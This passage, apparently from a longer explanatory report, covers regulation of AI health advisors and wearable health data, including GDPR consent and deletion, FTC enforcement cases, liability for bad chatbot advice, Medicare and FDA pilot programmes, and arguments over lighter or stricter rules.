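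In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both the watch company and the AI provider. It gives health data extra protection, and companies usually rely on explicit consent to use such data. Training a general AI model is a different purpose from advising Ruth, so the company needs a separate legal basis for it. If Ruth withdraws her consent, she can normally have the data erased. The United Kingdom has kept very similar rules.

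Deleting the reading may not delete everything derived from it. An advisor's memory could still contain a note that Ruth's heart rate rises when she is stressed, and a model trained on her data would keep what it had learned. European data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Removing one person's influence from a trained model is still difficult, so it is easier to keep the data out of training. A delete button should also list and remove the notes in memory that came from the data.

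Companies' promises about health data cover different things. OpenAI originally promised not to train its foundation models on conversations in ChatGPT's separate health area. ChatGPT can now use connected health data in any conversation, so the training terms for ordinary chats matter too. In 2020, Google promised the European Commission that for ten years it would not use European users' Fitbit health data for advertising, but that promise doesn't rule out using the data to train AI. Apple encrypts health data in its cloud so that even Apple can't read it, provided the user has turned on two-factor authentication. The encryption doesn't protect copies that the user has let other apps read.

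### Enforcement and liability

Regulators have taken more action over privacy and advertising than over bad advice. In 2016, the FTC settled with Aura Labs, which had advertised that its phone app measured blood pressure as accurately as a cuff. In 2023, in the first case under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, the drug discount company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million for sharing users' health information with advertising companies.

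The FTC can also target algorithms built with improperly collected data. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers settled a case about Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children, which had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. The company paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms it had developed from the data. Losing its model could matter more to an AI company than paying a fine.

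Users can also sue companies that receive their data. In August 2025, a California jury found Meta liable for collecting sensitive information from users of Flo, a period-tracking app, without their consent.

Injuries from bad advice are harder to prove in court. If Ruth stayed at home with chest pain because a chatbot reassured her, she would have to show what it told her, that the product was defective or the company was careless, and that earlier treatment would have helped. Her chat history would be important evidence, so deleting it to protect her privacy could weaken her case.

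A new EU directive may soon make it easier for European users to hold software makers liable for harm. It treats software as a product, whose maker can be liable without proof of carelessness, and it covers medically recognised psychological harm. Courts may presume that a product was defective if the technology makes this too difficult for the injured person to prove. The directive is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

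### Medicare and technology-supported care

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, does not pay for an ordinary wellness coach. It pays clinicians for remote monitoring only if the equipment meets the FDA's definition of a medical device. A company that avoids device status may therefore give up this income.

A newer Medicare programme, ACCESS, is more flexible. The government announced the ten-year test in December 2025 and planned to start it in July 2026. ACCESS pays organisations that use technology to manage conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and full payment depends on patients' results. AI advisors can be part of this care, but the organisation must be enrolled in Medicare and have a doctor responsible for clinical quality.

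The FDA runs a linked pilot called TEMPO. According to MedTech Dive, companies in the pilot can collect real-world data without first getting the usual premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

Paying for results is a sensible way to avoid paying for apps nobody uses, but regression to the mean could distort the payments. If Medicare paid for every patient whose blood pressure fell by at least 5 mm Hg, a company would be paid for about half of the people who start at 145 mm Hg in the earlier example, even if its advisor had no effect. Using a comparison group, or averaging many readings to set the baseline, would reduce this problem.

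### Lighter or stricter rules

One argument for lighter rules is that strict ones cause delay. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. MedTech Europe argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that a separate AI assessment would repeat checks that manufacturers of AI glucose monitors already have to pass. Most wellness advice is also low risk, so requiring a formal review before an app could recommend a walk after dinner would cost a lot and prevent little harm.

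In *Medical AI at risk*, Health Action International objected that Parliament's plan would have kept the high-risk label for medical AI but removed most of the obligations that go with it. MedTech Europe replies that device law would still provide the checks. The disagreement therefore depends on whether device law covers problems specific to AI, such as biased training data or a model that changes after approval.

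The argument for stricter rules is stronger for wellness products, because they may get no medical review. RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* describes two papers in *JAMA* that suggest low-risk consumer technology may need more scrutiny. Patient advocates and ethicists interviewed by MedTech Dive also wanted more oversight of general chatbots, which people use for health advice even when companies don't market them for it.

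Regulators could require companies to disclose more without reviewing every product before sale. They could require a company that displays blood pressure to publish how accurate its estimates are and in whom it tested them. They could also require companies that run large advisors to report serious injuries and tell users when a new model changes their advice. Meeting these requirements would cost companies much less than running a clinical trial for every update. The information would help doctors judge a warning from a patient's watch, and could help regulators notice a harmful advisor before thousands of people have followed its advice.
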